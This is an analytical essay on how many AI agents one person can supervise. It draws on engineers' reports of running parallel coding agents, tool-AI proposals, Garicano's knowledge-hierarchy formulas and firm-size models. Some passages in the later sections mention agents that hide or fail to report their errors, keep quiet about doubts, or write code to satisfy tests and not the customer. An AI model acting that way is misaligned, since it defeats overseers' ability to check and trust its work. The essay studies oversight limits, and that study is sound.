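# Span of control and knowledge hierarchies: how far people can direct an economy of AI tools

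## The question: how many AI tools can people direct?

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one supervisor directs. The term comes from the study of management, where the question is how many people a manager can supervise before the work suffers. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because some researchers and campaigners propose keeping AI as a tool that acts only on tasks people set and under their direction, never on projects of its own. An economy run this way can use only as many AI systems as its people can direct, so their span of control limits what it produces.

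*How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) is a first-hand account of that limit and how quickly it can move. In March 2026 Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for combining programmers' changes, allowed no more than two AI agents to run at once. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself once someone assigns it, and Duthu's were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each agent kept stopping for an answer or permission, and a third was too much. Eleven weeks later Duthu sometimes had a dozen running and found them less tiring than the two.

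The agents could now take a whole piece of work from a stated goal to a finished proposal, and a new screen listed which session was waiting for a reply. Duthu's capacity for interruptions does not seem to have grown. Two agents needing help in the same five minutes were as hard to handle in June as in March, but more than two almost never needed it that close together. Some of the effort Duthu saved also moved to colleagues. A person still reads every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), and Duthu concedes that making code easier for one engineer to produce made reviewing more work for the rest of the team. Duthu directs twelve agents, but the ratio of agents to people is lower if the reviewers' hours are counted, and Duthu gives no figure for how much lower.

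Other programmers report the same limit. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, called review speed the natural bottleneck. Anthropic's course page *Parallel sessions and subagents* advises people to start with two or three sessions and add more only while they can keep up with the reviewing. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, repeats Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel will wear a person out for the day by eleven in the morning. These are anecdotes from keen users, and the tools changed between one post and the next, so I would conclude from "two to twelve" only that the number is small and unsettled.

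A fleet is all the agents that one person or organization directs at the same time. Fleet and span can differ. Duthu's sessions often start further agents to challenge their work, and those belong to the fleet although Duthu deals mainly with the parent session. Fleet and span also differ in a firm with a management layer, which is a level of supervisors between the top of the organization and those who do the work. Ten people with ten agents each have a fleet of a hundred, but somebody may have to direct the ten people. So we need to ask how wide a span can get, whether adding layers of human managers lets a workforce direct more machines or only takes people away from directing machines, and whether AI that helps supervisors decide would widen each supervisor's span.

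### What the proposals ask for

The idea of tool AI predates current systems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps as his example. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best. A tool then shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, while an agent carries out the action. Under this definition, people who use tool AI take every action themselves.

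In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), of the Future of Life Institute, instead wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, chiefly by capping the computation used to train and run them. Most systems without that full combination would be allowed, and Aguirre's examples of tool AI include agents, provided they are narrow and controllable. The chapter *Engineering the future* sets two conditions for human control. First, people must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Second, where a system does act by itself, its scope must have guaranteed limits, with a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure, as in other safety-critical engineering.

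Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more passive design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a "Scientist AI" that takes no actions in the world. One component generates theories to explain data and another uses them to answer questions, both with explicit uncertainty, and human researchers decide what to do with the answers. They say the same system could also help with supervision, by serving as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design.

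People often describe such arrangements as keeping "a human in the loop", but the phrase doesn't specify how much work the human has. Gwern's human approves and executes every action. The user of a Scientist AI asks, reads and then acts. Aguirre's human takes the key decisions, so the number of agents one person can direct depends on how many decisions are key. A person could direct a good many agents if each needed one such decision an afternoon, but only a handful if each needed one every few minutes.

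### Two claims about the cost

Aguirre claims that a world that stops at tools "may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have barely begun to exploit the systems they already have, and that many of the most capable are narrow systems that the proposal would leave alone. Nuclear physics has physicists, who need better instruments. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would come later, and considers this a real loss, but thinks humanity can wait for the rest until somebody can build it safely.

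Others hold weaker versions of this hope. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government planning exercise, describes but does not predict a future in which people stay in the loop for most tasks and the economy booms. The experts Foresight Institute interviewed for its Tool AI scenario mostly preferred such a future for the near term, and a member of the project understood them to mean it as an interim stage. None of this is an estimate of what supervised tools could produce.

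The opposing claim is that requiring human direction limits output. Gwern's argument for it rests on Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the time a process takes cannot shrink, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision of a high-frequency trading program, better software can at most double the program's speed. If the overseer accounts for 1% of the delay, the limit is 100 times the current speed. As AI improves, the human step takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the reward for removing it grows. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, expects the same pressure on whole companies, since firms run by AI could operate much faster than firms run by people, even if the AI does basically what its makers intend.

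Gwern also argues that systems which can act learn better. This argument is about how capable tools can be, and it would hold even if supervisors had unlimited time. The claim that unsupervised rivals will outcompete supervised firms is a reason to doubt that a restriction would last. It is separate from the claim that supervision holds output down even where everybody obeys the restriction, and only this second claim depends on the span of control.

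Amdahl's law also limits the speed of a single chain of decisions, but a person can have several chains going at once. When one of Duthu's agents finishes a chore and waits a day for review, that chore takes a day longer, but the other agents keep working. This delay is ruinous for a trading program but hardly matters for a backlog of small repairs. In both cases, the reviewer's time limits how many tasks get through in a week.

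Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, puts a number on the cost. Sytsma compares two worlds in a growth model from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(A L_H)^{1-\alpha},$$

where *K* is capital, *A* the level of technology, *L_H* the number of human workers and α capital's share of output. AI helps only by raising *A*. In "Agent World", AI agents join the labor force:

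$$Y = K^{\alpha}[A(L_H + \omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha},$$

where *L_AI* is the number of agents and ω, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10, is how many human workers each one equals. Across many simulations with different parameters, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (the median gap is 2.6), and its output in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition is smooth, so the gap is an upper bound on what agents could add. Even so, tools would still be the better choice if they brought safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on one's attitude to risk.

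Sytsma sets *L_AI* to zero in Tool World by assumption, and says that the slower growth is unsurprising for that reason, so the 3.8 points don't measure how much human supervision slows growth. Duthu's agents, by contrast, exist and are supervised. In an economy of supervised agents, *L_AI* could be as large as the span times the number of people who supervise. With a span of zero, this economy is the same as Tool World, and as the span grows without limit, it approaches Agent World. Aguirre's optimism and Gwern's pessimism could then each be right at a different span, but neither of them estimates it. Even if the span is wide, the fleet can grow no faster than the human workforce while the span stays fixed. Widening the span from one to fifty would raise output enormously, but this would be roughly a one-time gain.

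### Approving everything, or only seeing the exceptions

A rule that people must direct AI can mean that a person approves every decision before it takes effect. It can also mean management by exception, where the supervisor sees only the cases that subordinates pass up. These allow very different spans of control. As a hypothetical example, if each agent reaches a decision every ten minutes and a person needs two minutes to judge one, a person who approves everything can supervise five agents. If the agents pass up only one decision in twenty, the same person can supervise a hundred. But those cases may be the hard ones, and if they take ten minutes each, the person can supervise only twenty.

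Making the agents twice as fast does not raise output here. A person who must approve every decision still gets through thirty an hour, now from two or three agents instead of five. Under management by exception, output rises with a lower escalation rate (the share of problems that subordinates pass up) or quicker answers, and economists' models of knowledge hierarchies express this as a formula for the span. The arithmetic leaves out the waiting that occurs when requests arrive in bunches, as they do in practice.

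Supervisors with wide spans have less control. A supervisor who sees only the exceptions depends on the agents to recognize them, and a mistake that no agent flags goes through unchecked. Aguirre's second condition, a guaranteed limit on what an agent can do, limits the damage from such mistakes. Requiring approval of every decision may not fix this, because Gwern points out that users check less as they come to trust a tool, and that people who oversee machines can end up approving whatever they are shown. Duthu's team is already choosing to check less. For simple changes, the reviewer reads the request and the test, checks that the change does what the request asked, and trusts the rest. Duthu does not yet know whether this is wise.

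Sumner (2026), an engineer at Anthropic, went further in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner had agents translate Bun, a large program, into Rust over eleven days, with 64 of them working at once in one phase. When something went wrong, Sumner mostly changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. Bun came with a test suite of about a million checks, and few jobs come with such thorough checks.

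### Why the supervisor's time is scarce

Economists call something scarce if more of it would raise output and nobody can get more for free. Machines can be plentiful while supervisors are scarce. A town with a thousand buses and fifty drivers can run more buses at once only by finding more drivers. When a supervisor spends an hour helping one agent, other agents that need help must wait, and the work that stalls can be worth far more than the supervisor's wage.

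The two inputs also grow at very different rates. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls 15 percent a year, which would leave it at about 4 percent of its 2025 level by 2045. In the projection Sytsma uses, the American population grows by about an eighth over the same period. A firm can copy an agent in moments, but it takes years to train a person to tell good work from bad in some field.

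The shortage of human supervision can be eased somewhat. People whose old tasks pass to machines can become supervisors, at least where they know enough to judge the results, and AI can do some of the reading and sorting that takes up supervisors' time. But if AI did all of it, people would no longer be directing the tools. How many minutes a person must still spend on each agent is an empirical question, and probably the most important one here.

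### What evidence exists

Formal models from the economics of organizations show what the span of control depends on and whether it rises or falls when one of those quantities changes. They can give a number only after someone has measured the inputs. Experiments can measure some of them. For example, a researcher can give one operator four simulated vehicles, then eight, and see where performance drops. But a short session provides little evidence of how years of practice or a bad week would affect performance.

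Company records show how many subordinates firms gave each manager when their own money was at stake, and whether that number rose when computers arrived. But those subordinates are people, who need encouragement and pay reviews but also notice when an instruction makes no sense. Remote supervision of vehicles and drones is closer to directing AI tools, because one person already watches several machines whose errors can injure somebody. But the ratios in use may reflect how many machines regulators would permit more than how many an operator could manage.

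Reports and usage logs from people who run software agents are the most direct evidence, but they go out of date fastest. Duthu's rule of two, for example, lasted about two months. Trials of AI in middle managers' work bear on whether the layers of management in between have to be human. Combining these measurements gives an estimate of how many people are needed to direct a given number of agents, but the estimate will be only about as reliable as the least reliable measurement.

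## Knowledge hierarchies: how requests for help limit a supervisor's span

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano models firms as knowledge hierarchies, in which workers solve the common problems and pass the rest up to supervisors who know more. Nobody in the model needs motivating or disciplining, so supervisors are there to answer questions. The limited time they have to explain what they know gives a formula for the span of control. Economists who study AI in firms still build on the model.

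### Who learns what

Garicano begins with one person working alone. In each unit of time this worker meets one problem, and produces one unit of output if able to solve it and nothing otherwise. Some problems come up often and others rarely, and learning to solve any of them is costly. Imagine the problems lined up from the most common to the rarest. Let *k* be how far along the line the worker has learned, *c* the cost of learning one step more, and *F(k)* the share of all problems that the worker can then solve. The worker chooses *k* to maximize

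$$F(k) - ck,$$

and so keeps learning until the next problem is so rare that its frequency has fallen to *c*. A bicycle mechanic learns to mend punctures and doesn't bother with a gear hub that comes in once a decade.

In a workshop with ten mechanics, one can learn about the gear hub and the others can ask. The other nine don't have to learn it, but their questions take up the first mechanic's time. Garicano calls this time the helping cost, *h*, and measures it as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. Only the helper spends this time, even when they don't know the answer, because they have to understand the problem before finding that out. Garicano assumes that *h* is less than 1, so explaining takes less time than doing the work.

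The workers should then learn the common problems, and the solver (whoever handles what the workers can't) should learn the rare ones. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the research that grew out of the model, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) prove this by showing that a swap improves any arrangement in which the solver knows the more common problem. Suppose a solver has learned a problem that makes up 5% of cases, and the workers have learned one that is equally hard to learn but makes up 1%. If they trade problems, everyone has as much to learn as before and the organization can still solve both, but the workers ask for help with 1% of cases instead of 5%.

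The hierarchy also depends on stuck workers not knowing who could help them. If they could label a problem they don't understand, they would take it straight to the right specialist, and there would be no chain of command. Since they can't, questions go up one level at a time, and people at each level answer the easy ones and pass on the rest.

### From the time constraint to the span

Suppose a solver has *n* workers, each of whom meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share *z* of them alone. The solver receives *n*(1 − *z*) requests, and each takes *h*. A solver whose time is exactly used up therefore has

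$$h \times n \times (1 - z) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}.$$

If a supervisor takes a twentieth as long to answer a request as a worker spends on a problem (*h* = 0.05), and workers solve 80% of problems alone (*z* = 0.8), the span is 100 workers. If workers solve 95% alone, the span rises to 400. Although they solve just under a fifth more problems alone, the span quadruples because they ask for help a quarter as often.

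A span of 400 is probably too optimistic, because the remaining 5% are likely to be the harder problems. If they take twice as long to explain, *h* is 0.1 and the span is 200. The original twenty requests per hundred problems took 0.05 each, or 1 in total. The five that remain take 0.5 in total, so the fifteen that disappeared took only about 0.03 each. If the remaining requests took four times as long as the original average, the improvement would not widen the span at all.

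Small errors in measuring *z* also matter more as *z* approaches 1. With *h* at 0.05, workers who solve 98% of problems allow a span of 1,000, and workers who solve 99% allow 2,000. Somebody who tests a few hundred tasks could easily fail to tell these two success rates apart.

If a solver must approve every decision, workers settle nothing alone and *z* is 0. The span is then 1/*h*, or 20 in this example, however good the workers' proposals are. It is lower still if the solver has to redo the work instead of explaining it. *The Turing Valley* (2024), a model of AI and wages, includes a case in which a person who receives a referral solves the whole problem alone. In that case, the hierarchy changes which problems the person handles, but they still handle one at a time.

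### When another layer of people pays

A solver who can't answer a question passes it up again. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg 2005; published as an article in 2006) sets out a general version in which the size of each layer depends on the number of problems the layer below leaves unsolved, multiplied by *h*.

For example, take 2,000 workers who solve 80% of problems, with *h* at 0.05 throughout. They send up 400 requests, which keep 20 supervisors busy. If those supervisors can solve all but 100, the next layer needs 5 people, and if those 5 can solve all but 20, one person at the top can handle the rest. Above the first layer of supervisors, the spans are only 4 and 5. People on both layers spend the same time per request, so *h* cancels out and each span depends only on the share of requests the lower layer can't solve.

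The best number of layers for a firm depends on how much it produces. In the survey's version, each firm must have exactly one person at the top. Without a rule like this, a corner shop could use a few minutes a day of a hierarchy as tall as Walmart's. With the rule, each number of layers has an output at which the average cost per unit is lowest, and that output rises with the number of layers. A tall hierarchy has a high fixed cost but a low cost for each additional unit, so it suits large firms.

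A firm adds a layer of management to save on learning. When it grows this way, everybody below the new layer can know less, and the firm pays them less. Teaching two thousand workers to solve rare problems would cost far more than hiring a few people who know how. But workers who know less ask for help more often, so each immediate supervisor can handle fewer of them.

This argument for layers is much weaker when the workers are AI agents. The firm in the example above has 26 people and 2,000 agents, or about 77 agents per person, and solves at most 2,000 problems per unit of time. If all 26 people worked in the bottom layer, they could direct 2,600 agents, and the firm would solve 2,470 problems, leaving the hardest 5% unsolved. When agents cost almost nothing and there are plenty of problems, dropping a hard problem and starting another is better than using a second person's time on it.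 Under those conditions, and with each layer's knowledge held fixed, a second layer of people never raises output per person once the agents solve half of their problems alone.

In some work, an unsolved problem does more harm than lost output. A hospital can't drop a patient and start on another, and a bridge with an unsolved fault is worse than no bridge. In such work, an upper layer may be worth having because it solves more problems, but it still reduces the number of agents per person.

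### Why faster agents do not raise output per person

In the formula, *h* is relative to the worker's time, so it changes when the worker speeds up. Suppose a request takes three minutes of a person's time and agents solve 80% of their tasks alone.

| Agent's time per task | *h* | Agents per person | Tasks per hour of the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 50 | 100 |
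| 6 minutes | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 minutes | 1.00 | 5 | 100 |

The last column stays the same because the person still answers twenty requests an hour and one task in five leads to a request. If *H* is the time per request in hours, the number of tasks per hour is 1/(*H*(1 − *z*)), which doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Somebody directing a hundred slow agents may therefore get no more done than a colleague with five fast ones. Fan-out, the ratio that researchers use for operators of several machines, also depends on how long a machine runs unattended and how long each intervention takes, so a higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean that more work gets done.

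In the bottom row, *h* is 1. Garicano's model has no hierarchies at that point, because a helper could solve a whole new problem in the time it takes to help. That reasoning assumes that helpers and workers are equally fast. If a person working alone would need an hour per task, supervising is still a hundred times as productive as doing the work, even though answering each request takes as long as the agent's whole task.

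Faster agents are still useful because the firm needs fewer of them for the same work and each task finishes sooner. An agent could also use the time it saves to make a second attempt or test its own result. If that lets it solve more problems alone, *z* and output per person both rise. Larger tasks also help, as they did for Duthu, because each answer then supports more output.

All of this assumes that supervisors' time runs out first. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, slides for a talk at the Bank of Spain, Garicano (2025) says that even with very strong AI, human time stays the scarce input as long as there are more problems worth solving than computers to work on them.

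### Cheaper help and cheaper knowledge

Technology can widen a span by lowering *h* or by raising *z*. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg separate the two in their 2005 model, in which people differ in ability and choose how much to learn. E-mail and mobile phones make it easier to ask for help, while databases and search make it easier to acquire knowledge. Both widen spans, but they have opposite effects on who makes decisions and on pay inequality among workers.

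When asking for help takes less time, workers learn less and ask more. Solvers then handle a larger share of the problems, so decisions move up the hierarchy. In one of the paper's numerical examples, *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the share of problems that the ablest workers solve alone falls from 80% to 78%. If they still solved 80%, the formula would give their supervisor a span of about 7.1. At 78% it gives about 6.5, so the extra questions offset part of the gain from faster communication. The same change makes a third layer worthwhile, and the paper's figure for the span of the person at the top jumps from about 6 to about 110. That figure appears to count everyone below that person, not only direct subordinates.

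When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn more and ask for help less often, so they make more of the decisions themselves. More people also work for themselves, because they need less help. If communication takes a lot of time, hierarchies also lose layers.

Pay differences among workers grow when workers learn more, because ability then matters more. In the same example of cheaper communication, the standard deviation of workers' pay falls from 0.119 to 0.091, while that of managers and entrepreneurs rises from 0.132 to 0.243. The 2014 survey explains the fall among workers with the example of Steve Jobs and Alfred Sloan as bosses. If they can run only small workshops, the best worker works for one of them and a slightly worse worker gets a worse boss. If they can run large teams, both workers get the same boss, and the better one loses much of the advantage. The survey calls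 this the "shadow of superstars". Cheaper knowledge, by contrast, widens pay differences within every group.

Software agents draw no wages, but the point about managers also applies to the people who supervise agents. Suppose one supervisor can solve 97% of all problems and another 99%. With the better supervisor, 100 agents get 2 more problems solved per unit of time, and 400 agents get 8 more. Better agents need less help, so one supervisor can direct more of them, which makes expert supervisors more valuable. This is why, in the model, the best solvers are matched with the best workers.

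An organization can use faster communication to widen each supervisor's span or to have people decide more cases. Suppose a better screen halves the time per request from 0.05 to 0.025. With agents that settle 80% of cases, the span doubles from 100 to 200. The organization could instead keep the span at 100 and have agents pass up 40% of cases, so that people decide twice as many as before. Human firms in the model move partway toward this second option because training is expensive. A firm with AI agents could choose it by buying a weaker, cheaper model or by setting a strong one to pass up more cases. Those who want people to keep real control might well prefer it.

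### Workers who do not know that they are wrong

According to the survey, workers in the model "don't know what they don't know", meaning they can't tell what kind of problem they have failed to solve. But they always know that they have failed, and the formula depends on this, because a worker who hands in a wrong answer as if it were right makes no request and takes up none of the solver's time.

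AI systems often fail in this way. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add such failures to Garicano's model. In their version, AI makes errors that only people who know the subject can detect, so those people must spend time validating its output. The model does not assume that more capable systems make fewer such errors. For all four ways of deploying AI in the paper, the ratio of workers to experts first falls and then rises as AI improves.

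The span formula is misleading when agents miss some of their own failures. If the hundred agents that fail at 20% of their tasks now notice only three failures in four, they pass up 15% of tasks instead of 20%, and the formula raises the span from 100 to 133. A company that estimates *z* by counting requests for help would record this as progress, even though the agents are no better at their work and about 5% of tasks (six or seven for each supervisor in each unit of time) now come back wrong without anybody knowing.

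The supervisor can catch these errors by checking everything. If checking one result takes a share *v* of the worker's time, the span becomes

$$n = \frac{1}{v + h(1-z)},$$

where *z* is now the share of tasks the agents really do get right. With *v* at 0.01, which is fast, the span is 50. If the agents improve from 80% to 95%, it rises to 80, where the original formula promised 400. Even with perfect agents it can't exceed 100, because somebody still has to look at each result to find out that it is perfect. Checking one result in ten would allow a span of about 114, but would miss nine in ten of the unannounced errors.

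When AI is confidently wrong, checking time probably matters more than helping time. Better tests, or a second AI that does the checking, may reduce some of it. The share of a supervisor's time that each subordinate still needs, however much AI helps, is the supervision floor, *f*, so the span can never exceed 1/*f*. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that spans will widen at first and then level off if each subordinate still requires a fixed amount of decision-making. The paper proposes testing this by measuring whether review time per subordinate persists as routine work is automated.

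An agent can also notice a problem and not mention it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another, notes that junior staff may keep quiet about a doubtful request when the person making it has much more authority. Its authors think the same could happen with AI. This affects the supervisor in the same way as overconfidence, but it may be easier to fix, because an organization can instruct agents to object.

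### Requests that arrive together

The formula balances averages. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge in a footnote that problems arriving at random would cause congestion and queues, and they avoid this by assuming that each worker faces a smooth flow of problems instead of one at a time. *The Turing Valley* makes the same assumption, which is harmless for an economist comparing two technologies, but a supervisor with exactly *n* agents would have no spare time.

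Supervisors need spare time to answer requests promptly, and this considerably reduces the number of agents they can direct. In the simplest queueing model, with independent requests and a single helper, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average time taken to answer a request, where *u* is the share of time the helper is busy. If requests take three minutes to answer, the average wait is about 12 minutes when the helper is busy 80% of the time and nearly an hour at 95%. These figures are somewhat too high, because agents that are waiting don't ask further questions. Still, a supervisor who wants agents to wait no more than about ten minutes should have nearer 80 agents than 100.

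Supervisors can shorten the waits by sharing a queue, so that an agent's question can go to anyone on call who understands the work. The theory allows this, since Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that their hierarchy could equally be a market in which workers pay consultants for answers, or one in which they sell the problems they can't solve.

Human workers mostly get stuck at different times and on different things, but a hundred copies of one AI model may all get stuck together. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of needing help, about 20 will ask at once, and rarely more than 28. If they all succeed or fail together, nobody asks four times out of five, and all hundred ask one time in five. The average is still 20, but when all hundred ask, a supervisor with time for 20 requests has five times as many as they can handle.

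However, those hundred requests are the same request, so one answer may settle them all. Sumner's changes to the agents' instructions during the Bun translation worked this way. Garicano's model leaves out this saving because no problem in it recurs and nobody learns from an answer. With software agents, an answer written into the instructions could raise *z* for the whole fleet. Correlated failures therefore hurt a supervisor who answers requests one by one, but may help one who notices that they share a cause. The dangerous case is a shared error that no agent reports, because the whole fleet is then wrong in the same way.

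### Effort and authority

Everybody in the model tries to solve the problem they were given. Other economists have studied hierarchies in which managers must watch for shirking, which takes time even when nobody needs help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* judged in February 2026 that most AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", but warned that imperfect alignment could still lead to undesirable behavior. It wouldn't take a hidden agenda to make the span formula fail. An agent that writes code to satisfy the test instead of the customer has done what a shirking employee does, whatever the cause, and the supervisor needs time to check for it. That time belongs in *v*, and careful work requires more of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that the number of agents an expert can oversee will depend on fatigue, the field and how much error is tolerable, none of which appears in Garicano's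 formula.

Under a tool restriction, the supervisor might also know less than the agent. Garicano's slides describe hierarchies as reflecting "knowledge, not power", as when junior doctors ask senior ones for help. A rule that people must direct AI gives them power whether or not they have the knowledge. Garicano accepts that authority can rest on things other than knowledge. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarizes a talk in which accountability was one reason given why AI cannot hold authority, since somebody has to pay when an agent breaches a contract or harms a third party.

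The time constraint also holds in this case, but its terms have different meanings. An agent would refer a decision to a person because the rules require it, even if the agent could have made it well. The helping cost would be the time the person needs to understand and decide, which could be long if the agent knows the subject better. And *z* would be the share of decisions the rules let agents make, so better agents would not widen the span until somebody changed the rules.

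## Firm-size models: scarce managers, lost instructions and delay

In Garicano's formula, a supervisor who has no time left gains nothing from another agent, so the span has a hard limit. Firms as a whole don't seem to have one. Some employ a dozen people and others more than a million, and economists have tried for about ninety years to explain why firms stop growing where they do.

Some of their explanations imply a ceiling on output, however many workers a firm adds. Others imply only diminishing returns, where each extra worker adds less than the one before but always adds something. A firm with diminishing returns still has a best size, because at some point the next worker costs more than the extra output is worth. That size grows when workers get cheaper, while a ceiling stays where it is. The difference matters a great deal for AI agents, which firms can copy and which cost less to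 run each year.

Canback, in *Limits of Firm Size*, asks why the largest firms haven't absorbed all the others, as they would if size had no disadvantages. Canback also asks why economic growth hasn't just added more firms of the same size in each industry, which would happen if every industry had a best size.

### One manager's attention

In 1934 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm can buy more of every input except coordination. It can hire workers and rent machines, but somebody has to weigh each decision against all the others, and several people can't easily share that work. Adding workers to a fixed amount of coordination then brings diminishing returns, as adding farmhands to one field does. Kaldor added that a firm needs coordination mainly when something changes. If demand, prices and methods stayed the same for years, the coordinator would have almost nothing to do,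 and coordination would no longer limit the firm's size.

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, built a theory of firm size on differences in managerial talent. Some people become managers and the rest become employees, and the economy's labor and capital are divided among the managers. As Garicano summarizes it in an online thread, a firm is one manager together with the labor and capital under that manager's control, and talent makes the whole bundle more productive. If *x* is the manager's talent and *M* the bundle of inputs, output is

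$$y = x M^{\theta}, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1.$$

The exponent θ measures how quickly the manager's attention thins out. Economists who fit models of this kind to data often choose a value near 0.85. Doubling the inputs then raises output by 80%, a thousand times the inputs yields 1,000^0.85, or about 355 times the output, and a million times the inputs yields about 126,000 times. At a million times the inputs, output per unit of input has fallen to about an eighth of its original level, but total output keeps rising without limit. Small changes in θ matter a lot at these scales, since a thousand times the inputs yields 251 times the output if θ is 0.8 and 501 times if it is 0.9.

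The manager's best size depends on what inputs cost. If a unit of input costs *w*, measured in output, the manager should stop at

$$M = \left(\frac{\theta x}{w}\right)^{1/(1-\theta)}.$$

With θ at 0.85, the outer exponent is about 6.7, so halving the cost of inputs makes the best firm size about a hundred times larger. A manager with 10% more talent should run a firm 89% larger, which is how Lucas explains why a few people run enormous firms. In Lucas's model, wages would rise if every manager tried to expand at once, because the number of workers is fixed. A firm that copies agents would face a similar rise in input costs only when computers run short.

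Diminishing returns alone don't rule out a ceiling. Output of *M*/(1 + *M*/100), for example, has diminishing returns but never exceeds 100. Lucas preferred a power function, which has no ceiling, because firms' growth rates seem not to depend on their size (Gibrat's law). Garicano notes that Lucas's model reproduces this pattern only if the span function is a power function. If managers hit a ceiling, large firms would grow more slowly than small ones. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes a paper which finds that very large firms become more common as countries develop, which also counts against a ceiling at the sizes reached so far.

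But the evidence comes from firms, and a firm a thousand times larger than another has many more managers. The single manager in Lucas's model represents all of them. An exponent of 0.85 therefore describes what happens when a firm adds both workers and layers of managers, and it is weak evidence of how much one person could get done with a thousand times as many agents.

Rosen's *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982) brought layers of management back into the model. The talent of the person at the top passes down the chain of command and multiplies the productivity of everyone below, so better managers control more than proportionately larger firms. The same multiplication can work against a firm if each level passes on less than it receives.

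### Instructions that pass through many hands

Adding layers of management to a large firm barely raises its proportion of managers. With ten subordinates per supervisor, a firm with 10,000 workers needs 1,000 immediate supervisors, 100 people above them, ten above those and one at the top. That makes 1,111 managers, or about eleven per hundred workers, and a firm a hundred times larger needs almost the same proportion. Goubko and Mishin report in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that the economist Martin Beckmann used this reasoning in 1960 to argue that the cost of managers can't limit a firm's size.

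Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, explained the limit on firm size by what is lost as instructions pass down the hierarchy. Subordinates carry out only part of what their supervisor intended, and the rest is loss of control. Williamson took the idea partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's copy of a line drawing of an owl, and by the end it had become a recognizable cat. Bartlett's subjects often believed they had passed on everything important.

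Let *a* be the share of the supervisor's intentions that survives each step, *s* the span and *n* the number of levels, counting the workers at the bottom. The firm has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, and its output is

$$y = (as)^{n-1}.$$

If each manager directs 10 people and 90% of an instruction survives each step down the hierarchy, another level multiplies the workforce by ten and output by nine. A thousand workers then produce what 729 would with perfect control, and a million produce what 531,000 would.

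Williamson's formula can be written as a power function, in which output equals the number of workers, *N*, raised to the power 1 + ln *a*/ln *s*, which here is about 0.95. To get Lucas's exponent of 0.85 with the same span, each step would have to lose 29% of the supervisor's intentions. Loss of control brings diminishing returns, but total output still grows without limit unless *as* is 1 or less, which with a span of 10 means that at least nine-tenths of every instruction is lost at each step.

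Williamson's firm does have a best size, because its payroll grows faster than its revenue. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the best number of levels as

$$n^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln a}\left[\ln\frac{w_0}{P} + \ln\frac{s}{s-\beta} + \ln\frac{\ln s}{\ln (as)}\right],$$

where *w*₀ is a worker's wage, *P* the price of a unit of output after materials, and β the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. Suppose a worker under perfect control produces twice the wage, pay rises by half at each level, and the span is again 10. If 90% survives each step, the formula gives 5.6 levels. Since levels come in whole numbers, the most profitable firm has five, with 10,000 workers. If 95% survives, the most profitable firm has eleven levels and ten billion workers, which is more than the number of people alive. The limit on size is real for any loss at all, but it can lie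 so far out that something else would stop the firm first.

The model so far holds the span fixed. In an extended version, Williamson lets the surviving share fall as the supervisor takes on more people, with *a* = exp(−*ks*²). This limits what one supervisor's team can produce, though the firm can still grow by adding levels. With *k* at 0.001, ten subordinates do the work of nine and twenty do the work of 13.4. Output peaks at about 22 subordinates, after which it falls so far that thirty produce less than twenty, and forty produce less than ten. Williamson also finds that larger firms should have more levels and narrower spans, but Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the particular formula.

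Williamson held that control loss would occur even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted, so it could also affect a chain of AI agents. Software can copy a written instruction exactly through a hundred steps, and every agent at the bottom can read what the person at the top wrote, which people in Bartlett's chain could not. But "make the website faster" doesn't tell an agent which page to fix. Somebody has to turn the aim into tasks, and each translation can depart from the original aim. Reports going up have to be shorter than the work they describe, because the reader's time is limited. Williamson made this point about expanding firms, where an executive who takes on more units must know less about each one.

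### Supervisors who need supervision

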